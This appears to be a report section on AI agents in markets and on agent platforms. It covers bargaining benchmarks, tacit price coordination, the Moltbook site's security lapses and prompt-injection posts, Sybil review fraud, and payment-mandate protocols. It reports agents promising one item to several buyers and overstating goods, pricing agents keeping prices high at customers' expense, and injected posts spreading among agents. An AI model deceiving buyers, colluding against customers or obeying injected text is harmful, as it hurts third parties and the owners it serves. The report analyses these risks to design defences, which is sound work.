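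Agents seem to do worse at bargaining. In Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026), a buyer's agent negotiates with a seller's agent over the price of one product, and its score is the share of the available gain it wins for the buyer. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, the available gain is $40. A price of $98 saves the buyer $2 of that, so the agent scores 0.05. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash closed nearly every deal but scored at or near zero. Telling GPT-5.4 to push for the best outcome raised its score by only 0.12.

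The seller was always Gemini 3 Flash, which did just as badly when it was the buyer, so a stronger model on the seller's side can't explain the result. The set-up may partly explain it, because the seller always made the first offer and asked for more than the buyer's limit.

Training can help small models bargain. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), it raised the share of job agreements that included the worker's preferred workplace from 39% to about 70%. But a model trained on marketplace haggling got a result worth nothing to its user in 63% of meeting-scheduling games.

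An owner may not notice that their agent bargains badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In parallel runs, some employees unknowingly got the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5 as their agent. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, compared with $18.63 when both were Opus. Yet people rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them. These were colleagues trading in a friendly market with $100 each from their employer, so strangers might well have done worse.

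### One phone, two buyers

Agents can also damage trust in a marketplace. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated consumers trading second-hand goods with each other, a kind of trade the Australian framework leaves out. Each market ran with 100 agents for 30 days, then the model being tested controlled 20 of the agents for another week.

All five tested models, including GPT-5.5, tried to promise the same item to more than one buyer under ordinary instructions, and all did so more often when given targets and deadlines. With ordinary instructions, the platform recorded 15% of the sellers' agreed deals as completed even though the seller didn't have the item or had overstated its condition. When Wang and colleagues told the agents to exploit other traders, that share rose to 33%, and average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the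 sellers had never held.

Accepting an offer on the platform didn't reserve the item, so an agent handling two conversations could behave reasonably in each and still sell the same phone twice. Reserving the item on acceptance would prevent this, but it would also keep the item off the market whenever a buyer didn't turn up.

### The arithmetic of high prices

When sellers keep prices high without an agreement, as the two agents did by matching each other's one-dollar increases, economists call it tacit collusion or tacit coordination. It works if each seller expects a price cut today to start a price war tomorrow.

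Suppose n sellers have the same costs and sell identical goods. Customers buy from the cheapest, and sellers with equal prices share the sales equally. If all of them charge the monopoly price, they earn a total profit of M in each period, or M/n each. A seller that charges slightly less earns nearly all of M for one period. Its rivals then cut their prices to cost, and no seller makes a profit again.

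How much the future counts depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the value today of one dollar of profit in the next period. It is lower if the owner is impatient or the market might not last. Keeping the price high for ever is worth:

M/n + δ(M/n) + δ²(M/n) + … = (M/n) / (1 − δ)

Undercutting is worth M. So a seller has no reason to undercut if:

(M/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ M

Dividing both sides by M and rearranging gives:

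δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

The discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 for two sellers and 1 − 1/5 = 0.8 for five. If M is $100 and δ is 0.5, each of two sellers gets $50 a period, worth $100 in total, which just equals the gain from undercutting. Each of five sellers would get $20 a period, worth $40 in total, so each would rather undercut and take the $100.

Software that changes prices every day meets this condition easily. At an interest rate of 10% a year, the daily discount factor is about 0.9997, which would be high enough for more than 3,800 sellers to meet it. So impatience isn't usually what keeps such markets competitive. To keep prices high, sellers also have to arrive at a high price without discussing it, keep new competitors out and notice when someone undercuts them.

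High prices are harder to sustain when rivals are slow to detect undercutting. If they take k periods to respond, the undercutting seller collects the whole market's profit, M, in each of those periods, and high prices can last only if δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of sellers and δ is the discount factor. With five sellers, the threshold is 0.8. If δ is 0.9, high prices can last when rivals respond after one period, but after three periods δᵏ falls to 0.729 and undercutting is more profitable. Software that tracks every rival's price reduces k, which makes high prices easier to sustain.

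High prices can last when the condition holds, but that doesn't mean sellers will reach them. To find out whether they do, one has to observe real sellers or run experiments.

### Sellers built on language models

Earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues found high prices among language-model agents selling slightly different products. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested a more competitive market, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most of the conventional learning programs they tested there ended up pricing near cost.

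The language models' results depended on how the researchers set them up. When two competing agents chose a price every period and saw the full history, including each other's prices, prices stayed so high that customers kept only 15% of the gains from trade. Customers kept 95% when the agents instead revised their pricing every 25 or 50 periods, using a summary of their own results.

These agents differed in several ways at once, including their prompts, so Bichler and colleagues also changed one feature at a time in a market where the sellers' products differed slightly. They measured prices on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit. Changing the form in which an agent gave its price made little difference. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the score on this scale, as did replacing the full history with a summary. All the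 changes together lowered it to 0.13.

Punishment doesn't seem to have kept prices high in every case. In one run, an agent undercut its rival in about a third of the last 100 periods and earned 66% of the profit, while the rival kept charging the maximum. In the textbook argument, the rival would have punished the undercutting by lowering its own price. In another run, four agents all settled at the maximum price, although three agents with the same set-up repeatedly undercut each other and then raised their prices again. Each was a single run, so they are weak evidence of how the number of sellers affects prices.

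*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use near-identical agents in very simple markets, while real sellers differ from one another. The experiments show that common ways of setting up an agent can produce high prices, but not how often this happens in real shops.

### German petrol stations

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from older pricing software. In the 2020 version of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues studied petrol stations in Germany, where such software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that used it, so they inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden shifts in how they set prices, such as more frequent changes or faster responses to competitors.

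Adopting the software raised profit margins by about 9% at stations with competitors nearby, but not at stations without any. Where exactly two stations competed, margins didn't change if only one adopted it but rose by 28% if both did (a little over 2 cents on a margin of 8 cents a litre). The increase took about a year to appear.

That pattern is hard to explain by the software's better demand prediction alone, since a station without competitors should have benefited from better prediction too. It is consistent with the programs slowly learning to stop undercutting each other. The evidence is limited because the researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software, and stations may have changed other things at the same time.

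The year-long wait may not apply to language models. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that older learning programs often needed long training and that competitors could exploit them. In one of Bichler and colleagues' runs, a language-model agent competing against a simple pricing rule matched the rule's price from the third period and followed it up to the maximum by the 21st.

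### Why the owner doesn't stop it

Suppose two shops' agents have settled on a high price and each shop earns $50 a day. If one owner tells its agent to compete, that shop might earn nearly $100 for a day and then almost nothing once the other agent responds. The owner does better by leaving the agent alone, which requires no bad intent. A test of the agent by itself would probably count this as a success, because the agent earned the profit its owner asked for.

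When pricing agents keep prices high, customers pay the difference and can't see what the price would otherwise have been. The agents' owners could notice but have no commercial reason to look, whereas the owner of an agent that bargains badly would want to fix it but may not notice. Legal liability might give owners a reason to look, if the law covers prices that nobody agreed on.

Warning agents against collusion may not be enough either. Huang and colleagues found that sellers' agents could still settle into exploitative strategies when nothing in the market enforced the warnings.

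### A lake that five agents share

Agents can also deplete a resource they all need. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a lake containing 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide how much to catch, and then they can talk. The remaining fish double before the next month, up to the lake's limit of 100 tonnes.

If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 tonnes remain and grow back to 100, so the group can catch 50 tonnes every month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 40 tonnes and recovers only to 80. After the second month it recovers only to 40, and in the third month the agents empty the lake. They have caught 160 tonnes, whereas taking 10 tonnes each for a year would have given them 600. But in the first month, each agent that took 12 tonnes did better than one that took 10.

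Most of the 15 models in the study destroyed the resource, and even the best sustained it in fewer than 54% of runs. Letting agents talk to each other helped, as did prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they planned to.

This is a 2024 result, and current models could easily work out the ten-tonne limit. It is less clear that they would keep to it while rivals took more. In 2025, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that OpenAI's o1 models, which reason before they answer, cooperated less in a game about funding a public good than some models that don't. Those models are also old now. The more recent *BazaarBench* results offer only an analogy, because Wang and colleagues didn't measure whether buyers lost trust. Buyers' trust is a kind of shared resource, since each seller gains from a false promise but all sellers lose if buyers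 stop believing them. GPT-5.5 made such promises without any instruction to cheat.

### When every buyer switches at once

Many agents making the same sensible choice can cause trouble even if nobody is greedy. Suppose 1,000 shops each have an agent that places one order a day with one of two suppliers. Each supplier can fill 600 orders a day, so together they can fill every order if each gets 500. Then supplier A reports a short delay, and all 1,000 agents order from supplier B, which can't fill 400 of the orders. The next day the agents see that B is late and A is idle, so they all switch to A and overload it.

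If only 10% of A's customers had moved on the first day, A would have had 450 orders and B 550, and both would have filled every order.

Shops that rely on the same model are more likely to move together, and better models may make this worse. Kireyev found that more capable models chose hotels more consistently. But choices differed between models: given the same options, GPT-5.4 spent an average of $247 a night and Microsoft's small Phi-4 Mini spent $393. A market with a mix of models should therefore be less prone to sudden rushes in one direction than one where everybody uses the same model.

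Financial markets had a similar problem before language models, in the flash crash of 6 May 2010. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, one large trader used a program to sell about $4.1 billion of contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and traded them back and forth among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster, even though there were few real buyers.

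Each program followed its rule. The selling program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more sales, which is often true but wasn't that afternoon. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard eventually halted trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the contract's price steadied and began to recover, although many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes.

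### What a market operator can do

A market's operator sees every agent's prices and orders, so it can look for patterns that no single owner could find. Bichler and colleagues argue that this population-level monitoring needs the full sequence of prices, because the same average can come from stable high prices or from sellers who take turns undercutting each other. False alarms are a serious problem because sellers can raise prices at the same time for innocent reasons, as petrol stations do when oil becomes more expensive. The operator therefore also needs data on costs, which sellers may not want to share. An operator that takes a percentage of each sale can itself gain from high prices, so an outside body may have to do the monitoring.

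Reading agents' reasoning is not enough to ensure that they price competitively. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models as sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched how it set its prices still charged more than the competitive level.

The operator could instead hide competitors' prices from sellers' agents. This lowered prices in some of Bichler and colleagues' experiments, but in a mixed market, an agent that couldn't see its rival's price still learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable. It is also hard to hide prices from sellers while showing them to customers. For example, Germany requires petrol stations to report price changes promptly so that drivers can compare prices, but competitors can read the same data.

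Quotas suit shared resources. A limit of ten tonnes per agent would prevent overfishing in the lake, provided that someone knows the right limit and adjusts it as conditions change. If the limit is too low, fish that could safely be caught are left in the lake. The quota must also limit each owner's total catch, since otherwise one owner could register five agents and take 50 tonnes.

A marketplace could remove the reward for speed by holding all offers for 30 seconds and then showing them together in random order. Stock exchanges use a version of this, the batch auction, which collects orders and settles them at the same time. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that current protocols for agents cover access, payment and identity, but not who gets something that many agents want. Random order would be fairer to sellers, but it wouldn't make a careless assistant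 compare the offers, and every customer would have to wait.

The operator can limit stampedes by making agents reconsider their supplier at different times, as in the example where only 10% moved. Some shops would then stay too long with a failing supplier.

A delay can also make price coordination harder if it stops rivals from responding quickly to a cut. But if sellers had to announce price changes in advance, rivals could match a cut before it attracted any customers, so no seller would have a reason to cut prices.

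Circuit breakers pause a market when prices or orders move too fast. They give people time to assess what is happening, and in 2010 a very short pause was enough to steady the futures market. But a pause also blocks people with good reasons to trade. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges halted trading nearly 1,300 times, which made it harder to work out what some funds were worth. A hospital that needs supplies may be less able to wait than an investor. Circuit breakers also do not address tacit coordination, where the problem is that prices hardly move.

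### What competition authorities have said

The clearest official statements concern pricing software in general, but their wording also fits AI agents. In its 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the European Commission compares a pricing algorithm to an employee or outside consultant working under the firm's direction. The firm is still responsible for illegal pricing when an algorithm chose the price. The US Federal Trade Commission argued similarly in 2024, in a case about software that landlords used to set rents. It said that competitors may not use a shared algorithm to do what would be illegal in person, even if they sometimes depart from its recommendations.

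Both positions work best when competitors have agreed on something, such as using the same service in the same way. If two agents only watch each other's prices and stop undercutting, there may be no agreement. Competition law in the US and the EU generally allows a firm to adapt independently to its rivals' prices. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" for this reason, although the customers in their simulations still paid high prices.

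One proposal is to test the whole pricing system instead of looking for bad intentions in its prompt. The tests would vary the competitors, the information the agent receives and how often it can change its price. Sellers would also keep records of the model version, the instructions, the information the agent received and any human changes to its prices. An authority could then rerun the agent with a rival's prices hidden and see whether the agent's price falls. A lower price would suggest coordination but wouldn't prove that anyone had agreed to it.

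## Moltbook: agents meeting without a common authority

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that Matt Schlicht opened on 28 January 2026. It works much like Reddit, except that only agents may post, comment and vote, while people watch. As the operator, Schlicht could have enforced rules for every agent, as a marketplace can. At first he enforced very few, so agents met there much as they would in the Australian framework's open tier, where strangers interact without a common authority.

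Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. An owner gave the agent Moltbook's joining instructions, the agent registered for a key (a kind of password), and the owner claimed the agent with a public post on X. The agent then ran on a schedule, reading new posts and deciding whether to write something. Snyk (2026), a security company, audited the joining instructions in March and found that they told agents to fetch strangers' posts and act on them, and to download and follow further instructions from the site.

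Within days, accounts on the site were debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and publishing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, and the site is still running. In June it listed 2.9 million registered agents, but only about 207,000 of them had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts.

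### An unlocked database and 17,000 owners

On 31 January, researchers at the security company Wiz found a database key in the code that Moltbook's pages sent to every visitor. Publishing such a key is safe if the database has its own rules about who may read or change each record, but Moltbook's database had none. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that anyone could read 1.5 million agents' login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and thousands of private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI's services.

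An outsider with an agent's token could post as that agent. Even after the site's first repairs, Wiz could edit a live post, so an attacker could have added new instructions to a post that thousands of agents would read. Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability about three hours after Wiz first reported the problem. This was an ordinary web security failure that would have exposed a forum for people just as badly.

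Wiz also found about 17,000 owners in the database and some 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 agents per owner. That average may be far from typical. A few owners could plausibly have registered most of the agents, because Moltbook didn't limit registrations and a simple program could create accounts by the million. For example, if 16,990 owners had one agent each, the other ten would have had about 148,000 each. Many of the accounts may never have had a working agent behind them.

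The table also doesn't prove that there were 17,000 different people, since one person could hold several owner accounts, and it can't show who wrote the posts. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots", but someone who owns 88 agents may let them all run unattended. Wiz did establish that Moltbook had no way to tell an agent from a person with a script.

### Who was writing the posts

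In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to tell agents from people by the timing of their posts. An agent on a schedule posts at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompts it at odd moments breaks the pattern. Li scored each account by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the mean gap. Four gaps of 4 hours give a score of 0. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours also average 4 hours, but their standard deviation is about 5.2 hours, so the score is 1.3.

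Li treated scores below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced. These shares are rough at best, because a spam program that posts in bursts looks human-influenced, and a person who posts their own text on a timer looks autonomous. Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. But Li writes in one place that the irregular accounts came back first and in another that the scheduled agents did.

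Other evidence of manipulation doesn't depend on that score. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in Li's initial data, almost all on one day and often within seconds of each other. Some of the agents' apparent culture also came from the site. Many posts referred fondly to "my human", a phrase in Moltbook's own instructions.

*Form Without Function* (2026) compares agents' behaviour before and after changes to those instructions. The amount of posting, commenting and spam changed when the instructions did, which suggests that the operator could have fixed much of this behaviour. The flattering tone and uniform vocabulary stayed the same, so they probably came from the language models.

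Moltbook is therefore poor evidence that agents left to themselves start religions or turn against people, but better evidence of what owners will allow. The agents could hold private data and run commands, and their owners connected them to a site where any stranger could write to them. Fixing the database did not remove that risk.

### 506 attempted attacks

Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it in the hope that the agent treats it as an instruction. *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (Riegler and Gautam, 2026) found 506 posts containing prompt injection among the 19,802 collected from Moltbook's first 72 hours or so, or 2.6%. One account wrote 60 of them, nearly all identical, asking agents to upvote the post and follow another account.

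The sample covered almost half of the site's posts but under 1% of its registered agents. Riegler and Gautam suggest that the majority of agents, which don't post, could be a "dormant botnet" waiting for such instructions. That inference is weak, because an account can't follow instructions unless an agent is running it.

The figure also depends heavily on which posts the researchers collected. 10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) covers 228,684 posts from the first 17 days. On 31 January alone, two linked accounts published 1,884 injection posts, 1,018 of them in one minute. 10a Labs classed 18.28% of all posts as harmful, but most of these were "manipulative", the category on which its reviewers and its AI classifier disagreed most. Only 1.48% were malicious, meaning they involved scams, password theft or harmful code. Keane's *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) used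 a different definition and sample and found an injection rate of 10%.

All three counts measure attempts. 10a Labs did not investigate whether any agent obeyed, and Riegler and Gautam's data couldn't show whether any did. Upvotes wouldn't reliably show it, because people could vote through scripts and, for a while, outsiders could write to the database.

*OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that posts containing risky instructions were more likely than other posts to draw replies that warned against them or appealed to norms. This is mildly encouraging, but some agents may have followed the instructions without replying, so it doesn't show that most agents resisted.

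### How an instruction spreads

An agent's model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's post both as text, and it can't reliably tell the two apart. If the agent mistakes the post for an instruction, it may act on the post and, as Lee and Tiwari showed, pass it on to other agents. An agent can also save the post in its memory and repeat it after the site has deleted the original.

Whether this dies out or spreads depends on how many agents read each copy and what share of them repost it. Suppose 50 agents read each copy. If 1% of them repost it, each copy produces half a new copy on average, and the chain soon dies out. If 4% repost it, each copy produces two more on average, and after five rounds there are about 63 copies. At the 4% rate, cutting either the number of readers or the share who repost by slightly more than half would stop the growth. No one has published either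 number for Moltbook.

The site can reduce the number of agents that read malicious instructions by limiting how fast accounts post and removing duplicate posts, which would have caught the floods of 31 January. Attackers can vary their wording, though, so owners also need to make their agents less likely to obey such instructions and limit the harm if they do. Reid and colleagues recommend treating all outside content as untrusted data and removing anything that looks like an instruction. Some instructions will still get through, so an agent that reads a public forum shouldn't also have access to its owner's bank account.

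Malicious instructions can spread even among agents that don't read each other's posts. Reid and colleagues describe a shared tool, such as a translation service, that starts returning hidden instructions along with its normal results. Agents at dozens of companies could receive them, and some would pass them on in their summaries.

OpenClaw had a related problem with its "skills", which are add-ons that contain code. Fortune (2026) reported that 14 fake skills posing as cryptocurrency trading tools appeared on its skills site within days. Publishers can sign their tools cryptographically so agents can check where a tool came from and whether anyone has changed it since. But criminals can also sign their tools, so someone still has to vet the publishers.

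### One seller with 88 friends

When an agent meets a stranger, it might check what others say about it. Suppose a reputation score is the share of reviews that are positive. An honest repairer has 18 good reviews out of 20, or 90%. A dishonest one has 2 out of 10, or 20%. It then registers 88 more agents, the average for a Moltbook owner, and each leaves it a good review:

(2 + 88) / (10 + 88) = 90 / 98 ≈ 92%

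The dishonest repairer now looks better than the honest one. Seventy fake reviews would have been enough to make them look equal. Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Requiring a long history doesn't help much, because the fake agents can spend months praising each other. If the repairer's score falls, it can abandon that identity and start again.

Charging for registration would help deter fraud when the stakes are low. At $10 per identity, posting 70 fake reviews from separate identities would cost $700, which is more than a $50 fraud would earn but much less than a $10,000 one would. The fee would also put off honest people who run several agents.

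Reid and colleagues cite the Moltbook figures as some evidence that people fabricate identities. The figures show how easy this would be, but owning many agents is deceptive only if the owner passes them off as independent. Scores can also mislead without fraud. Reid and colleagues note that language models give too much weight to praise when they summarise what agents say about each other.

### Tying agents to people

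The most direct remedy is to tie every agent to a verified principal and count principals instead of agents. The system could then ignore all 88 reviews from the repairer's own agents, and the score would return to 20%. In *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025) propose registries and unique identifiers for AI systems, comparing them to the transponders that let ports track ships. The analogy is limited because ships, unlike AI agents, are expensive and hard to copy.

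For this to work, a person mustn't be able to register as several principals. Proof of personhood would give each person only one root credential, and all their agents would link to it. Issuers could check passports, phone numbers or bank cards, but Reid and colleagues warn that such checks are hard to scale. The checks would also exclude people without the right documents, and some people would sell or lend their credentials. Companies need separate rules because one person can own several.

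Privacy is another serious objection. If every agent reveals its owner's identity, a shop could link someone's purchases to the medical questions their agent asked elsewhere. A better design would reveal only that two reviewers are different people, and give each agent a separate pseudonym on each site. Investigators would then need a lawful way to learn the name behind a pseudonym after a fraud, and somebody would have to protect the records linking pseudonyms to names.

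Decentralised credentials avoid the need for a central register. An issuer signs a statement about an agent, for instance that a verified company runs it, and anyone can check the signature without contacting the issuer. A credential can also record what a customer has authorised the agent to buy. This still depends on issuers that people trust, and not all agents have credentials. A commercial platform can issue them to its own agents, but it has little reason to issue them to an agent that someone runs at home. Sites that reject every agent without credentials would lose honest visitors.

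Stolen credentials are also hard to revoke, because the issuer has no reliable way to warn everyone who might accept them. The usual remedy is to make credentials expire quickly. A 24-hour limit gives a thief at most a day, but an agent that runs for months must then renew its credential daily and may have to stop work if a renewal fails. On Moltbook, a leak exposed every agent's login token at once. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with a valid token could act on the agent's behalf, so even a perfect register of owners would have identified the wrong person when someone else used the token.

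### Is there a Let's Encrypt for agents?

A website's security certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real owner of an address. Certificates became normal because Let's Encrypt issued free ones that browsers accepted. Reid and colleagues note that agents still have no comparable issuer, and that nobody has both the authority and the funding to set one up. They suggest that a standards body might do it with government money.

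No such issuer seems to have emerged by late 2026, although several companies want to become one. GoDaddy, which sells web addresses, offers certificates that tie an agent to an address and a particular version of its software, and it keeps a public log of the certificates it has issued. When an owner releases a new version, the old certificate stays valid for another 24 to 72 hours, which could be a problem if the old version had a security hole. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* describes another commercial service. Neither service is close to the universal acceptance of Let's Encrypt.

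The standards are also unsettled. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common format for agents' certificates, on the grounds that none exists. In July this was still an individual's draft, which the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main standards body, had not endorsed. Under another Internet-Draft, from June 2026, the companies that provide agents would vouch for them and take responsibility for how they operate. That might suit large platforms, but someone running an agent at home would still need a provider willing to take responsibility for it.

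Even a successful copy of Let's Encrypt would solve only part of the problem. Let's Encrypt certificates prove control of a web address, so a computer can issue them cheaply, but a fraudster can get one for every address they own. An equivalent for agents would make it harder to impersonate someone else's agent, but it would not stop the repairer from collecting 88 valid certificates unless the issuer also checked who was behind them, which is expensive.

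## A purchase made by agents across several organisations

A seller can use a certificate to check whose agent it is dealing with, but not how much that agent may spend. Reid and colleagues describe a company that sends a procurement agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch its negotiation with the suppliers' agents over several days. Meanwhile, the company realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in its access system. The agent checked its limit only once, at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

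Suppose the price is $16,000. The supplier did nothing wrong and may already have set the servers aside. The buyer can't cancel the order on its own, so it has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

Half of this arrangement already exists. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers within set limits, but according to Reid and colleagues, people still negotiate for the suppliers.

### Who knows about the new limit

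The company may rent its agent from a provider, which rents the model from a developer. With the supplier, the marketplace and the payment firm, that makes six parties. In a typical arrangement, each would see roughly the following parts of the purchase.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Its instructions, its current limit and its own records | The limit, and which deals need a person's approval |
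| Provider of the buyer's agent | The agent's messages, its use of tools and the limit it stored | When the agent checks its limit |
| Model developer | The text going in and out of the model, if the developer hosts it | The model's training and general safeguards |
| Supplier, through its agent | The messages between the two agents, its own costs and its stock | Its offers, and whether it accepts an order |
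| Marketplace | Messages and orders on its platform | The rules for confirming, cancelling and disputing orders |
| Payment firm | The amount, the payer and the payee | Whether the payment goes through |

Only the buyer's access system contained the new limit. The provider's software could have read it but didn't check it again. The other four parties had no access to it, so each of them could do its own checks properly and still let the deal through. The model developer might train a model to recheck limits more often, but the developer can't know that this customer has changed one.

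### Four chances to stop the deal

Reid and colleagues propose a confirmation before the final deal and a period in which the buyer can still cancel this purchase. They also recommend narrower delegation and renewed authorisation for agents inside one company. These remedies apply here too, because the fault lay inside the buyer's company.

Narrower delegation means that whoever hands over a task passes on only the authority the task needs. Passing on a smaller amount wouldn't reliably have helped here, because the original limit was wrong. If the procurement agent had passed 80% of its limit to a second agent that placed the order, the second agent could still have spent $16,000. Separating negotiating from buying would have been better. The agent could then negotiate for any length of time, but would need a new permission to accept one supplier's final offer, and the company's system would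 issue that permission under the $10,000 limit. A permission that expired after a day would have had a similar effect.

The most direct remedy is renewed authorisation, in which ordinary software compares the price with the current limit just before the agent accepts, and blocks the order if it is too high. The agent and the supplier would still have wasted several days bargaining over servers the agent couldn't afford. Reid and colleagues therefore say that a change of permission should interrupt an agent during a long task. Neither measure would help if the buyer corrected the limit an hour after the deal.

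To confirm the terms, both agents write them out in a fixed format before the deal becomes binding. If only the agents read this confirmation, the buyer's agent will accept $16,000, because its recorded limit is still $20,000. The confirmation has to go to a person, or to software that has the current limit. Confirming the terms is more useful for catching misunderstandings, such as when one agent has included delivery in the price and the other hasn't.

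The marketplace could set a 24-hour clearance period after each deal, during which the buyer can cancel the order if somebody notices the mistake in time. The company could compare the day's deals with the current limits every evening. The drawback is that the supplier has to hold the servers without knowing whether it has sold them. Buyers could also abuse the clearance period by agreeing deals with five suppliers and cancelling four. A 1% cancellation fee would discourage that, and the buyer in this case would lose $160 instead of being stuck with a $16,000 order.

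If a company can afford only one of these measures, it should probably recheck the limit at the moment of purchase. This check needs no cooperation from the supplier or the marketplace and costs almost nothing per order.

### Recording what an agent may buy

The supplier needs a way to check whether the agent has permission to buy. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google introduced for messages between agents, carries requests and replies but doesn't by itself tie a payment to a person's instruction. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), also from Google, adds that link with mandates, which are signed digital documents. *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a chapter of an online book, explains that the mandates travel as structured data inside ordinary Agent2Agent messages.

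AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the permission into two mandates. The checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy specific goods, and the payment mandate shows the payment firms that it may pay for them. Both contain a fingerprint of the seller's signed terms, a short code that changes if anyone alters the terms. This stops an agent from using a payment approved for one order to pay for another.

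When nobody is there to approve the final order, each mandate comes in an open and a closed version. In the server purchase, it would go roughly like this:

1. On Monday the agent drafts open mandates for server hardware costing up to $20,000, valid until Friday.
2. A purchasing manager reads and signs them on a "trusted surface", a screen that ordinary software controls, with no language model involved. The mandates include the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
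3. On Thursday the supplier signs its final terms, with a price of $16,000.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for exactly those terms and sends them with the open ones.
5. The supplier and the payment firms check the signatures, the fingerprint and the conditions that concern them, then return receipts.

Every check succeeds even if the manager cut the limit in the company's own system on Wednesday, because the signed mandates still have a limit of $20,000. The specification recommends making open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, but it doesn't include a way to withdraw one early. If these mandates had lasted only a day, the agent would have needed new ones on Thursday, and the manager would presumably have signed for $10,000.

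AP2 also has a direct mode, in which a person sees and signs the final order. In that mode, the manager would have seen the $16,000 price and could have refused. But if a person has to approve every order, the company loses much of the benefit of using an agent.

The agent could also use the same mandate more than once. If it showed a $20,000 mandate to two suppliers and agreed to pay each $16,000, both orders would be within the limit but together they would cost $32,000. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. However, this rule depends on the agent obeying it, and AP2 treats shopping agents as potential attackers. Neither supplier can see the other's order. The firm that supplies the payment details could catch the second order if both payments go through it and it keeps track of them.

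AP2 doesn't yet cover delegation between shopping agents either. If the procurement agent hands the order to a specialist agent, the two companies' software has to determine how much authority passes with the order.

### What the signature proves

Signed mandates are good evidence of the terms. Under *AP2 Mandates*, an extension of the related shopping protocol UCP, the buyer's side signs a document that already includes the seller's signature, so the supplier can't later claim the price was $18,000, and the buyer can't plausibly deny that its agent accepted $16,000.

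Signed mandates are much weaker evidence of what the buyer wanted. The agent drafts the mandate, so if it misread "ten servers with installation" as "ten servers", the manager may sign the shorter version without noticing the difference. A signature also can't show that both sides understand "delivery" in the same way, or that the person using the manager's key was the manager. Nor does it show whether the deal was good, since the agents that bargained so badly in Microsoft's tests could have had valid mandates.

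In this purchase the mandate would hurt the buyer, because it proves that the manager authorised $20,000, while the buyer's evidence that the limit had changed is in a system the supplier never saw.

### Cards, standards and disputes

The card networks have built their own versions. Mastercard Agent Pay replaces the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict to a registered agent. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework records what the user authorised. According to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body best known for login standards, Mastercard developed it with Google and made it compatible with AP2. Because shops block automated visitors, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol has the agent sign its requests so that a shop can distinguish it from an unwanted bot. The signature does not stop the agent from exceeding its budget.

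None of this is a settled standard. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026) announced that it would develop common specifications, starting from AP2 and Verifiable Intent. Members from Visa and Mastercard chair the group working on payments. Mastercard completed real agent-led business transactions in Australia and New Zealand that same month, according to DesignRush's *Google, Mastercard Hand AI Payment Standards to FIDO Alliance*. A few successful payments show that the technology works, but they provide little evidence of how disputes would be handled.

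AP2 sets out how to check the evidence in a dispute. The person checking recalculates the fingerprint of the terms, confirms that both mandates refer to it, and matches each receipt to its mandate. The specification doesn't specify who wins, how long anyone must keep the documents or how to obtain them. There is no automatic way to retrieve a checkout mandate, so a payment firm that holds only the payment mandate may have to ask the seller or the buyer's agent what the buyer ordered, and either might be unwilling to produce the record.

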